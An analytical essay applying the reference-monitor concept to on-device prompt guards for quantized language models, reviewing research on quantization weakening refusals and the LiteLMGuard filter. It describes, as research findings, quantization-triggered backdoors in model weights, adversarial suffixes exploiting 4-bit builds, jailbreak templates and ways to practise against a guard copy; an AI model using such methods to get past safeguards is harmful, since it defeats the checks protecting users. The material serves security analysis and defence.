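# Can a prompt filter on the user's own device be a reference monitor?

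## The reference monitor and what it assumes

A reference monitor is a computer security concept for controlling what programs may access. When a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, a mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what that program may do, then allows or blocks it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the concept for the US Air Force with three requirements. The mechanism must check every access, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, gives the same three requirements in nearly the same words, though none of the catalogue's standard baselines (low, moderate or high) includes the entry.

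Phones and laptops can now run small language models on their own processors. To make a model fit, developers shrink its *weights*, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, by storing each number in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This is called *quantization*. Some developers also put a filter, or *guard*, in front of the model to decide whether a prompt may reach the model or an answer may reach the user. The guard corresponds to Anderson's checking mechanism, and the *guarded model* behind it corresponds to the secret file. Whether the guard can do a reference monitor's job depends a good deal on who is attacking it, because Anderson was writing about computers that the attacker could not physically get to and open.

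### The Air Force's problem

In 1972 the Air Force's computers were large and expensive, so each was shared by many people, who did not all hold the same security clearance. To protect classified data, the Air Force could either buy separate machines for separate work or clear every user to the level of the most secret item on the system, and both options were expensive. Anderson thought a proper solution might cut the cost of running the systems that handled classified data by 20 to 40 percent. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) notes that two commands estimated that less than one percent of the data on their planned systems would be classified, yet both still had to build protection into the whole system.

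The existing defences were locks, procedures and encrypted lines, which put a barrier around the machine and its users and left everyone inside it trusted. Anderson's panel, ten people from universities, industry and government, worried about an attacker already inside, whom they called the *malicious user*. This person has a legitimate account and sets out to get data they have no right to. The panel's concern was that this person could write programs, whether the motive was espionage or a grudge. Management at the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon encouraged users to write programs, and a user who can program can use the computer itself to attack the operating system that keeps users apart.

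The panel was less worried about a user who could only type queries into a fixed program, but it still saw a risk. Such a user could keep trying commands that made no sense in context, nonsense parameters and unexpected interruptions until something failed. People try to talk chatbots out of their rules in much the same way.

Anderson doubted the strategy of fixing flaws as they turned up. "Tiger teams", groups that tested systems by trying to break into them, had succeeded every time the panel knew of. Anderson added that even if a team had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown. The panel wanted a mechanism that people could show to be correct by examining it, before anyone attacked it.

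### Subjects, objects and references

A *subject* is anything that can act on the system's resources, usually a user or a program running for that user. An *object* is anything a subject can act on, such as a file, a program, a printer or a stretch of memory. A subject can also be an object, as when one program stops another. A *reference* is a single attempt by a subject to read, write to, execute or otherwise use an object.

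An *access matrix* records what is allowed. It has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the permitted kinds of use. Anderson took it from a paper by Graham and Denning. A two-by-two example might look like this:

| | Weather archive (unclassified) | Flight plan (secret) |
|---|---|---|
| Program run by a cleared analyst | read, write | read |
| Program run by an uncleared contractor | read | nothing |

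Suppose a program the contractor is running tries to read the flight plan. The mechanism looks up the contractor's row and the flight plan's column, finds no permission, and refuses. If the program tries to write to the weather archive, the mechanism finds permission only to read, and refuses again. The mechanism always uses the row of the user running the program, so if the analyst runs a program the contractor wrote, it has the analyst's permissions.

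Anderson used "reference monitor" for the idea that every reference goes through such a check, and "reference validation mechanism" for the hardware and software that implement it. The idea doesn't specify what goes into the matrix's cells, and even perfect enforcement doesn't correct bad entries. Irvine, in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, stresses that an organisation has to work out its own policy and that the concept provides no way to judge whether that policy is good.

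Separating policy from enforcement helps to sort out complaints about guards. If a guard's makers chose to forbid harmless medical questions, the policy is at fault, and a reference monitor cannot fix it. If an attacker gets prompts past the guard without its checking them, enforcement has failed. A guard that reads a forbidden prompt and wrongly passes it is harder to classify, since the policy may be sound and nobody has bypassed the guard. This is also an enforcement failure, because the mechanism applied the policy incorrectly.

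### The three requirements

Anderson listed tamper resistance first and gave it the shortest defence. The mechanism must be "tamper proof", because it can't provide security if somebody can alter it. The second volume adds that nobody can certify a system whose mechanism an attacker could alter "either programatically or manually", which covers physical tampering as well as hostile programs.

*Complete mediation* is the later name for Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. Anderson foresaw that designers would want to exempt some programs from the check, and held that those programs would then become part of the security apparatus, so they too must resist tampering and be small enough to test. An exemption may make the system faster or simpler to build, but it always adds to the code that must be verified.

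*Verifiability* requires the mechanism to be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Anderson's reason is that the mechanism *is* the security of the system, so someone has to be able to establish that it works correctly in every case and that no reference bypasses it. Without that, there is no basis for certifying anything. In the stronger wording of the second volume, the mechanism must be small enough to test exhaustively if necessary, a condition Anderson equated with being capable of proof. Smallness matters only because it makes verification feasible, so a tiny program whose behaviour nobody could work out would also fail the requirement.

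Each of the three properties is of little use without the others. Even complete test results no longer apply if an attacker can replace the mechanism after the test. A proven, unalterable mechanism doesn't protect a file that can be reached without going through it. Irvine goes further and treats the three properties together as necessary and sufficient for any system that claims to enforce access controls securely. She also mentions a debate at a 1997 IEEE security symposium over whether the reference monitor concept still suited modern ways of building systems. Its defenders won by a large margin, though a vote is weak evidence. The three properties are sufficient only under certain background conditions, which Anderson listed and which a phone does not obviously meet.

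### GCOS III, which failed all three

Anderson applied the requirements to a real system, the Honeywell 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The machine had a checking mechanism that was effective for part of its work.

The hardware had a *bounds register*, which held the limits of the running program's memory area. When a user's program tried to reach an address in memory, the hardware compared the address with those limits and blocked access to anything outside them. This was a simple reference monitor. To read a tape or print a page, however, the program had to call on the supervisor, GCOS III, which was, in Anderson's phrase, "in effect an extension of that user" while it carried out the request. Most of GCOS III ran in a special supervisor state, in which the hardware suspended the bounds check. Mediation was therefore incomplete, because a malicious user could avoid the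 check by getting the supervisor to make the forbidden reference.

Anderson explained the reasons for this design in the second volume. Machines of this type had only two states, and a program that could reach any part of memory could also control input and output. A service routine that needed to fetch a few numbers from the caller's area had to enter the unrestricted state. On most systems the routine could not tell who had called it, so it could not judge whether the request was proper for that caller. Stricter software checks were possible but would have slowed the machine considerably.

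If the whole operating system counts as the checking mechanism, GCOS III achieves complete mediation, but the mechanism is then too large to verify. Anderson considered this defence and replied that GCOS III and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse and test completely.

For tamper resistance, Anderson cited the success of several penetration exercises and gave no argument from the design. One test of a related system overlapped with the panel's work. According to the computing history site Multicians, the Defense Intelligence Agency had built a system on GECOS III (an alternative spelling of the name) and wanted to use it for several levels of secrecy at once. Between July 1971 and August 1972, teams from the intelligence agencies attacked it and took it over so thoroughly that they controlled it from a distant terminal.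 The system never received certification. A successful break-in shows that something failed, but not that anybody altered the checks, so this verdict is less well supported than the other two. Still, an attacker who controls the operating system can presumably alter any checks it contains.

### The exception for query systems

Anderson did allow that one kind of system, the query system, might be made secure on the hardware of the day. It is the closest thing in the study to a prompt filter. Users put questions to a database through a single program and can do nothing else. Anderson accepted this arrangement as long as the designers built the checking mechanism into the query program, the mechanism properly checked all references to the database, and users had no way to use the query facilities, or anything else on the machine, for general programming.

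Even then, someone involved in building the query program, or the software underneath it, might have left a *trap door*, a hidden feature that switches the checks off. In the second volume, Anderson described how an accomplice might open it by typing a unique string of characters. The only protection he could offer was to employ cleared and highly reliable people for every part of the work.

A chat window with a guard behind it closely resembles a query system, since the user types, the guard checks the input, and the model answers. But a query system bans general programming, whereas a phone runs apps from many developers and the person using the chat window can install more. The chat window may be a query system, but it runs on the kind of general-purpose machine that the panel found difficult.

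### What Anderson left to others

The study lists the conditions that the reference monitor concept assumes but its principles do not cover. The system has positively identified every user at all times. The computer, storage media and terminals are physically protected, and the lines between them are protected too. The hardware either works properly or tolerates its own faults. Anderson thought existing techniques could meet all these conditions, with some reservations about fault tolerance, which he did not expect to matter much for security.

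This division of labour was sensible for the Air Force. Sentries and locked doors kept strangers away from the hardware, and the reference monitor dealt with people who came in through a terminal. This also explains the remark about manual alteration, which would otherwise seem to conflict with the assumption of physical security. The mechanism did not have to withstand physical tampering because others were responsible for preventing it. If the attacker owns the hardware, the mechanism still needs that protection, but nobody is there to provide it.

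### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Three years after Anderson's study, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave designers rules that security courses still teach. Its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight, and several apply directly to guards.

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They spelled out consequences that Anderson had left implicit. The rule applies during startup, shutdown, crash recovery and maintenance, as well as normal running. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also calls for caution about saving time by reusing the results of earlier checks, because the system may then keep allowing access after permission has been withdrawn.

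*Fail-safe defaults* is the rule that a mechanism should deny access by default and allow it only in specified cases. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this rule because it makes mistakes easier to notice. When such a mechanism fails, it tends to refuse somebody who should have got in, and that person complains. A mechanism that looks for cases to refuse tends to fail by letting somebody in, which may never be noticed in normal use. A guard that scans prompts for forbidden content breaks this rule, since it lets through whatever it fails to recognise. It is hard to blame the designers, because nobody can list in advance all the acceptable things a person might say to a general-purpose assistant.

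Two more of the rules matter for software that ships on many devices. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small and simple, because ordinary use does not exercise improper access paths and only line-by-line inspection will find them. *Open design* means that protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret, and that would include a guard that a vendor puts on every phone it sells.

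They also borrowed the *work factor* from physical security. It compares the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the attacker's resources, though they warned that it applies to computers only imperfectly. In their example, a four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities, which may be enough if the attacker has to type each one at a terminal. A program that made a thousand attempts a second would try them all in under eight minutes. Attackers who have a copy of a guard on their own machine can likewise try as many prompts as they like, with no one counting their attempts.

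Both the bounds register and a guard depend on other parts of the system. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware, software and settings whose failure would break the security policy. On the Honeywell machine it included practically the whole operating system, which was Anderson's complaint about size. For a guard on a phone, it includes the processor, the code that starts the phone, the operating system, the program that runs the model, the guard's own weights, and whatever setting determines that the guard is switched on. The third requirement applies to all of these together, even if the guard itself is small.

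### From the mainframe to the phone

Most of the reference monitor's terms translate easily to a prompt filter. The subject is an app or the user typing into it, and the object is the guarded model. A reference is one run of the model on one prompt, and the guard should check every run. Saltzer and Schroeder call this arrangement a *protected subsystem*, which their glossary defines as a bundle of programs and data in which only the bundle's own programs can access the data, and outsiders can call those programs only at designated entry points. A guard and its model should form such a bundle, with the guard at the only entry point.

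There are two places where a prompt guard does not fit the reference monitor model neatly. In an access matrix, the decision depends on who is asking and for what. A guard has to pass some prompts and stop others according to what they mean, even when the same user sends them all to the same model. The closest equivalent in 1975 was protection based on content, such as a rule that lets a clerk see only the salaries below $15,000 in a file. Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned such protection as a topic of current research but did not cover it in their tutorial. Even the salary rule only compares two numbers, whereas a guard usually has to judge a passage of ordinary language, often with a small trained model of its own.

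The model is also a file, so anyone who copies the weights can run them with different software and no guard. An access matrix for a phone therefore needs a column for reading the weights as well as one for running the model, and a guard that checks only prompts covers only the column for running it.

### Who is attacking

At least four people might want to defeat a guard, and they start from very different positions.

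One of them writes a document or web page containing text meant to steer the model, and the phone's owner asks the model to summarise it. This attacker has no account on the phone, runs no program there, and can only supply text. But the text arrives inside the owner's request, so it has the owner's permissions, much as the contractor's program had the analyst's permissions when the analyst ran it.

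The developer of another app on the phone is much more like the malicious user of 1972. This attacker writes code that runs on the same processor and uses the same storage as the guard, and the operating system has to keep that code and the guard apart.

An attacker can publish doctored weights, for either the guarded model or the guard, that behave normally until a particular phrase appears in a prompt. This is Anderson's trap door, which is triggered by a unique string of characters. Anderson proposed having cleared staff write the sensitive code under secure conditions, but someone who downloads a model from the internet generally has no such assurance about the people who trained it.

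These three are *outside attackers*. None of them owns the device, and the owner would normally want the guard to stop them.

The *owner-attacker* has physical possession of the phone and wants the guarded model to answer what the guard forbids. An owner can do anything the other attackers can, by pasting in hostile text, installing an app written for the purpose or loading altered weights, and can also open the case. Saltzer and Schroeder knew that the intruder may be "an otherwise legitimate user", and Anderson's whole study is about such a person, but their legitimate users sat at terminals while somebody else ran the machine. Saltzer and Schroeder defined "unauthorized" as contrary to the wishes of the person who controls the information. On a phone it is not obvious who that is, because the vendor wrote the policy and may well regard the model as its property, while the owner has the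 hardware that stores both the model and the guard. They also remarked that contracts, ignorance or barbed wire fences can supply some of the protection a system needs. The vendor can't put a physical barrier between the owner and the phone, so it is left with its terms of use and the hope that most owners will not know how to get around the guard.

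## A prompt filter in front of a quantized model

The model on a phone is usually a quantized copy of one that its developer tested at full precision, typically 16 bits per weight. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, points out that the copy inherits the original's safety evaluation and that people rarely test the copy itself. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but if quantization damages that training, the phone needs another check in front of the model. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that quantization sometimes does damage it, but the effect varies so much between models and quantization methods that the number of bits is a poor guide to it.

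### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Four bits can represent only sixteen numbers. The quantizing software therefore splits the weights into small groups, often of 64, and gives each group its own scale of sixteen evenly spaced values, from the group's smallest weight to its largest. It rounds each weight to the nearest value on its group's scale and stores that value's position, a number from 0 to 15.

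Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. The range is 0.75, so the sixteen values are 0.05 apart. Five of the group's weights would come out like this:

| Original weight | Stored position | Value when the model runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.07 | 5 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.12 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.31 | 12 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

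When the model runs, the software converts position 8 back to −0.30 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.10. The file does not contain the original weight, 0.12. With 8 bits, the scale would have 256 values about 0.003 apart, and the largest possible rounding error would fall from 0.025 to about 0.0015.

Each group also stores its lowest value and its step size. At 16 bits each, these add half a bit per weight, so *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) lists such a "4-bit" model at 4.5 bits per weight. A model with three billion weights shrinks from 6 gigabytes to about 1.7.

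More elaborate methods include AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to choose the rounded values, and Q4_K_M, a format from the program llama.cpp that uses a different scheme. Two 4-bit copies of one model, or *builds*, can therefore be about the same size but contain quite different errors.

### How rounding can change a refusal

A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Earlier research that Kaya builds on found that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of the reply, and on a single direction in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A reply that opens with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, and one that opens with "Sure" usually goes on to help. When the two openings are almost equally likely, small errors in the weights can switch the model from one to the other. People who quantize models mostly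 check that the copy is still capable, and a copy can pass that check whether it refuses or helps.

*MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for quantized models, offers a more specific explanation. According to the paper, rounding blurs a model's internal distinctions between harmful and harmless requests, and the layers that recognise harmful ones are affected most because they rely on fine distinctions. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found some support for this. Neurons that reacted differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But this was true across the quantized models generally, so it doesn't explain why some stopped refusing and others kept refusing.

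Kaya asked whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. In one of the study's two tests, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and measured how often the model continued into harmful content. Most of the counts came from a *judge model*, a second language model that reads and labels each reply. The 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B continued 24.2 percent of the time, against 18.0 percent for the original. In the other test, the models received *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get a model to break its rules, and wrote the whole reply themselves. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8 percent of the time, less often than the original's 45.0 percent. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

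Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors within each group or replaced them with random noise of the same size. Averaged over six such versions, the changes nearly vanished (+0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B). Reversing the sign of every error appeared to reverse the effect, though neither reversed result was significant on its own. Adding only half the error to Llama-3.2-3B lowered its compliance by 5.8 points, while its ability to predict text hardly changed. The effect therefore seems to depend on the particular pattern of errors in a build. This fits poorly with the idea that rounding generally weakens refusals, although the evidence comes from only three small models.

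Nor had the Llama build become better at recognising harm. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that merely resembled jailbreaks.

### Refusals before and after quantization

The evidence has been mixed since at least *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024). *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) cites that study for weaker resistance to attacks at low bit widths and for more toxic output. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites it for the finding that 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness compared with coarser compression.

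Kadadekar compared refusals with ordinary measures of text quality across 51 combinations of six models and several formats, and found that refusals fell sharply in some models. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 61.8 percentage points after AWQ and 68.2 points after GPTQ, while its main quality score rose by about 8 points. The refusal rate of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell by 55.5 points under GPTQ. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds lost at least ten points of refusal with quality intact, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved all seven. The six Q4_K_M builds were much steadier, and none changed by more than 2.7 points according to the judge model. Kaya also found no significant shift with Q4_K_M in the two models tried. This agreement is encouraging, but neither study explains why Q4_K_M should be safer.

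*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 1,067 difficult questions. QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded, was the safest of three 4-bit methods for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Five linguists rated some of the Llama answers and judged 90.6 percent safe for the original model, 90.8 percent with QUIK at 4 bits, and 78.8 percent with a different method at 2 bits.

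In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B, which originally answered only 0.3 percent of harmful requests, or 29.8 percent when they made its choice of words more random. Under those more random conditions, the AWQ version answered 42.4 percent. Their results for methods that retrain the model during quantization are more worrying. With just ten harmless sample conversations, these methods raised the 0.3 percent to between 16.9 and 42.3 percent at 4 bits, and ten harmful ones raised it as high as 85.3 percent. Whoever picks the sample data can evidently make the model much less safe, on purpose or by accident.

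*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compares two sizes of Qwen3. The table includes some of its results alongside those of the other studies. Figures can be compared within a row but not between studies, because the studies used different prompts and judges.

| Model | Build | What the study counted | Original | Quantized | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | harmful requests answered | 29.8% | 42.4% | Chen and colleagues |
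| Llama-2-7B | AWQ, 8-bit | harmful requests answered | 29.8% | 39.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QUIK, 4-bit | safe answers | 93.1% | 93.3% | Kharinaev and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4-bit | safe answers | 93.1% | 89.5% | Kharinaev and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | QUIK, 4-bit | safe answers | 84.8% | 76.4% | Kharinaev and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | safe answers | 84.8% | 83.1% | Kharinaev and colleagues |
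| Qwen3-4B | AWQ | harmful requests answered | 14.7% | 11.0% | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit | harmful requests answered | 14.7% | 19.0% | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4-bit | harmful requests answered | 56.7% | 77.6% | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit | harmful replies continued | 18.0% | 24.2% | Kaya |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit | jailbreaks answered | 45.0% | 34.8% | Kaya |

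Quantizing a model to 8 bits is generally safer than quantizing it to 4. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds differed significantly from its original after correction for the number of tests. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) recommends 8 bits as a default for accuracy on medical questions. In its 4-bit results, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy best on one medical exam but also had the largest fall in refusals, 17.8 percent.

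Some of the smaller losses reported for quantized models may not be net losses. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, counted harmful prompts that the original model refused and the quantized one answered. They found 8 percent at 8 bits and 10 percent at 4 for Phi-3.5-mini, 2 and 5 percent for Llama-3.2-1B, and 1 and 4 percent for Gemma-2-2B. But this count leaves out prompts that the original model answered and the quantized one refused. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit quantization changed the verdict on 3 to 10 percent of prompts while the overall rate stayed about the same. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports a clear case, though from rounding a model's working memory instead of its weights. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B answered 20.2 percent of the prompts it had previously refused, yet its total refusal rate fell only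 from 35.6 to 33.4 percent.

An answer can also be too incoherent to use. Agnihotri and colleagues counted 42 percent of the 4-bit Qwen3-1.7B's replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3 percent of the original model's. Some of the 4-bit model's apparent new willingness to help is therefore probably just repetitive text.

### Models built to misbehave once quantized

An attacker can exploit the information that rounding discards. In the numerical example, the software stores every weight between 0.075 and 0.125 as position 8. The attacker can therefore move a weight anywhere in that interval without changing the quantized model, as long as the ends of the group's scale stay the same.

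Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. The attacker starts with a model that misbehaves and trains the bad behaviour out of it, but keeps the weights within limits that guarantee the same quantized result as before. Anyone who tests the full-precision file finds a well-behaved model, but quantizing it for a phone produces the malicious one. This is the sort of trap door Anderson worried about, except that the victim activates it by quantizing the file.

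The researchers first attacked simpler quantization methods. *Mind the Gap* (2025), from the same group, extended the attack to GGUF, the family of formats llama.cpp uses. Across three models and nine GGUF types, the quantized model could differ from the full-precision one by 88.7 percentage points in how often it wrote insecure code, and by 85.0 points in how often it inserted content the attacker chose. Q4_K_M's steadiness in ordinary use therefore does not protect against someone who has prepared the weights for this attack.

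Agnihotri and colleagues tried to exploit quantization without changing the weights. They searched for a single 20-token string that, when added to a harmful request, would make the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B comply while the original still refused. On 426 new prompts, the string widened the gap between the two models' compliance rates from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly because the original refused more often. The 4-bit build's compliance rose only from 44.1 to 46.2 percent. So far, the serious version of the attack requires control of the model file.

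### Why put the guard outside the model?

A vendor that ships one build on every phone can deal with accidental damage by comparing that build with its original, as Kaya recommends. This doesn't help someone who downloads an already quantized model from a public website, because they have no original to compare it with and the uploader may be an attacker. According to *MOMAT*, quantized models on small devices typically run without a separate safety model. A guard that reads the prompt before the model does can refuse it regardless of how the model would have responded. Nakka and colleagues give this as their reason for making LiteLMGuard independent of the model. Their system is this report's main published example of a prompt filter that runs on a phone.

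The researchers first built a training set of 2,440 prompts called Answerable-or-Not. They took 61 categories of harm from an existing catalogue of risks, ranging from leaking private information to encouraging a mental health crisis. For each category, they asked GPT-4o, through ChatGPT, for 20 prompts that it could answer, which they labelled YES, and 20 that it could not, which they labelled NO. Both kinds deal with sensitive subjects, so a classifier can't succeed just by reacting to the topic.

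In reference monitor terms, the labels are the policy, and they came from GPT-4o's own output about what it would refuse. "Cannot answer" is also a slightly odd criterion, since it covers both questions whose answers are dangerous and questions the chatbot lacks the information to answer, and the guard learns the same label for both.

The researchers then trained seven classifiers on the data and kept the most accurate, a version of ELECTRA with about 15 million parameters (weights). ELECTRA is a language model that was first trained to spot words that another program had swapped into sentences. Further training on the YES and NO prompts teaches it to give each whole prompt a single label. Adapting each ready-made model took 5 to 30 minutes on a single graphics card.

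The finished guard sits inside an Android chat app. When the user sends a prompt, ELECTRA labels it YES or NO. The app passes the prompt to the guarded model if the label is YES and blocks it if the label is NO. All of this happens on the phone. The guard doesn't check the model's answers, so a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt would go straight to the user.

### How often the guard is wrong

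ELECTRA correctly labeled 97.75 percent of the test prompts from its own dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.92 percent and a false negative rate of 1.61 percent. Nakka and colleagues don't define which label counts as positive, but they describe the task as detecting whether a prompt is answerable, so the positive label is probably YES. A false positive would then be a forbidden prompt that the guard lets through.

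They don't give the size of the test set either, but the percentages nearly determine it. All of them fit a set of 488 prompts, which is exactly a fifth of the data, with 248 of the positive kind and 240 of the negative:

- 7 errors among 240 prompts make 2.92 percent.
- 4 errors among 248 prompts make 1.61 percent.
- 477 correct labels among 488 prompts make 97.75 percent.

If YES is the positive class, the guard let through seven forbidden prompts and blocked four acceptable ones. If the labels are reversed, it let through four forbidden prompts and blocked seven acceptable ones. Either way, the headline accuracy reflects only eleven mistakes, too few to estimate the error rates with any precision.

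The better-known figure of 94 percent comes from a second test with prompts from outside the dataset. The researchers took 50 harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection and 120 from the Behaviors collection, and presented each one directly and in the form of two jailbreaks, DeepInception and AutoDAN. The 94 percent is filtering accuracy, the share of all prompts that the guard filtered correctly. Every prompt in this test was harmful, so the guard caught 94 percent of the harmful prompts and missed 6 percent. That miss rate is about twice the rate on the guard's own data, if YES is the positive label.

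The test therefore doesn't measure wrongful refusals. The only evidence on those is the four (or seven) acceptable prompts that the guard blocked earlier, which came from sensitive topics. The guard might make fewer mistakes for someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with emails, or it might make more, because the training data contain no category of everyday requests.

Speed is the guard's clearest success. In the researchers' tests on a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21, the average delay was about 135 milliseconds. The Pixel was the slowest, with averages around 155 milliseconds and a longest single delay of about 480. Few people would notice a wait of that length before a chatbot starts to reply.

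### How many harmful answers it prevents

To see whether the guard made the whole system safer, Nakka and colleagues ran seven quantized models on phones with the guard off and then on. These were Gemma, Gemma-2, Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini, RedPajama, Llama-3.2 and InternLM-2.5, which have between 1.9 and 3.8 billion parameters. The first of their two formulas gives the *unsafe response rate*:

unsafe response rate = (1 − safe responses ÷ all responses) × 100

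The second compares the rates with and without the guard, and they call the result *relative safety effectiveness*:

relative safety effectiveness = (1 − rate with guard ÷ rate without guard) × 100

Averaged over the models, the second figure was at least 87 percent. This is the reduction in the number of harmful prompts a model answers once it has a guard, not the share of harmful prompts that end safely. If a model answers 80 of 100 harmful prompts without a guard, a cut of 87 percent means it still answers about 10. A model that answered only 20 would still answer two or three. The example of 80 is realistic, because Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 each gave unsafe responses to more than 80 percent of harmful prompts even without a jailbreak.

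The 87 percent is also a little lower than the 94 percent of harmful prompts that the guard caught. One possible reason is that the models were especially likely to answer the prompts it missed. Another is that a single miss makes a large relative difference when a model was already fairly safe.

The researchers counted safe responses with a detector that Zou and colleagues had proposed for research on attacks. Agnihotri and colleagues describe a detector from the same source as one that looks for typical refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Under such a test, a reply without a stock phrase counts as unsafe even if it is nonsense or harmless. When Agnihotri and colleagues attacked their 4-bit model, the phrase detector reported 80 percent compliance and a judge model reported only 46 percent. Kadadekar found a gap of 65 points between the two methods for one build. The rates above 80 percent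 for the unguarded phone models could therefore be well above the true ones. The relative figure is probably more reliable, since it mostly reflects how many prompts the guard blocked, and a blocked prompt is safe however responses are counted.

Nakka and colleagues blame quantization for what Phi-2 and RedPajama answered, but they tested only the quantized versions and so have no full-precision baseline. Kadadekar's result for Phi-2 under GPTQ makes the explanation plausible for that model, although the phone version used a different quantization method. Some models may have refused little even before quantization. In the clinical study, models that weren't trained to follow instructions refused 10 to 31 percent of harmful requests, compared with 37 to 75 percent for models that were. The guard is useful whether quantization weakened a model's refusals or the model rarely refused to begin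 with.

### Jailbreaks aimed at the wrong target

The guard blocked every DeepInception prompt and did nearly as well as the best competitor against AutoDAN. However, both attacks were designed to overcome a chat model's training, not to get past the guard, which is a separate classifier. DeepInception wraps a request in layers of fiction so that the chat model will comply. AutoDAN generates jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the versions that work best on a chat model.

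The guard may have achieved its perfect score against DeepInception just by recognizing the distinctive template that the attack's prompts follow. A guard that rejected anything resembling the template would also score 100 percent, and the test included no harmless stories in the same format to check for this.

An attacker who knew about the guard would look for wording that ELECTRA labels YES and the model still responds to as the harmful request. Nakka and colleagues have published their dataset, training code and app code, so anyone with a graphics card can train a close copy of the guard in half an hour and practise on it at home. Publishing was good practice, and Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to assume that attackers know the design anyway. The 94 percent measures the guard's performance against people who haven't practised on a copy.

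### Larger guards, and quantizing the guard itself

Most guard models are far bigger. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current ones have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take seconds to respond on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. Examples include IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3, whose smallest version has 1 billion parameters. In the phone study, only ShieldGemma beat LiteLMGuard overall, by about 4 points, with more than a hundred times as many parameters. But that comparison used only harmful prompts, so a guard that just refused more readily would have scored higher.

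Recent research is moving towards smaller guards. The small classifiers in the same 2026 paper are trained to imitate Llama Guard 3 and are meant to run on ordinary processors. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) also presents classifiers for ordinary processors, and it describes several ready-made guards, including Llama Guard 3-1B and the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, as unreliable when moved from one task to another. The small classifiers are attractive for phones, but they and ELECTRA have not been run on the same test, so they can't be ranked fairly.

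The bigger guards would probably need quantizing to fit beside the guarded model, and rounding could change their accuracy. None of the studies described here measured this effect. Kaya came closest, using a 4-bit judge and a quantized Llama Guard 3 to label replies, but listed this as a limitation and did not compare them with full-precision versions. In principle, rounding can change a guard's verdict on borderline prompts, just as it can change a chat model's response to them. Kaya's results on chat models suggest that the direction of the change could differ from build to build, so only the accuracy of the build on the phone counts.

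LiteLMGuard can mostly avoid the problem because its 15 million parameters take up only 60 megabytes at 32 bits each, which leaves little reason to quantize them. A guard with a billion parameters needs 2 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than a three-billion-parameter model it might be guarding needs at 4 bits. If the guard's developers quantize it to save space, an attacker who can supply its weights could exploit the same weakness that Egashira and colleagues did.

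### A user who turns into the attacker

Nakka and colleagues defend against what they call an *Open Knowledge Attack*. An outside attacker alters a model so that quantization removes its safeguards, then uploads it to a public repository. An ordinary user downloads the model to a phone and notices while chatting that it refuses very little. The user grows curious, asks for more and more harmful information without using any jailbreaks, and eventually becomes an adversary too.

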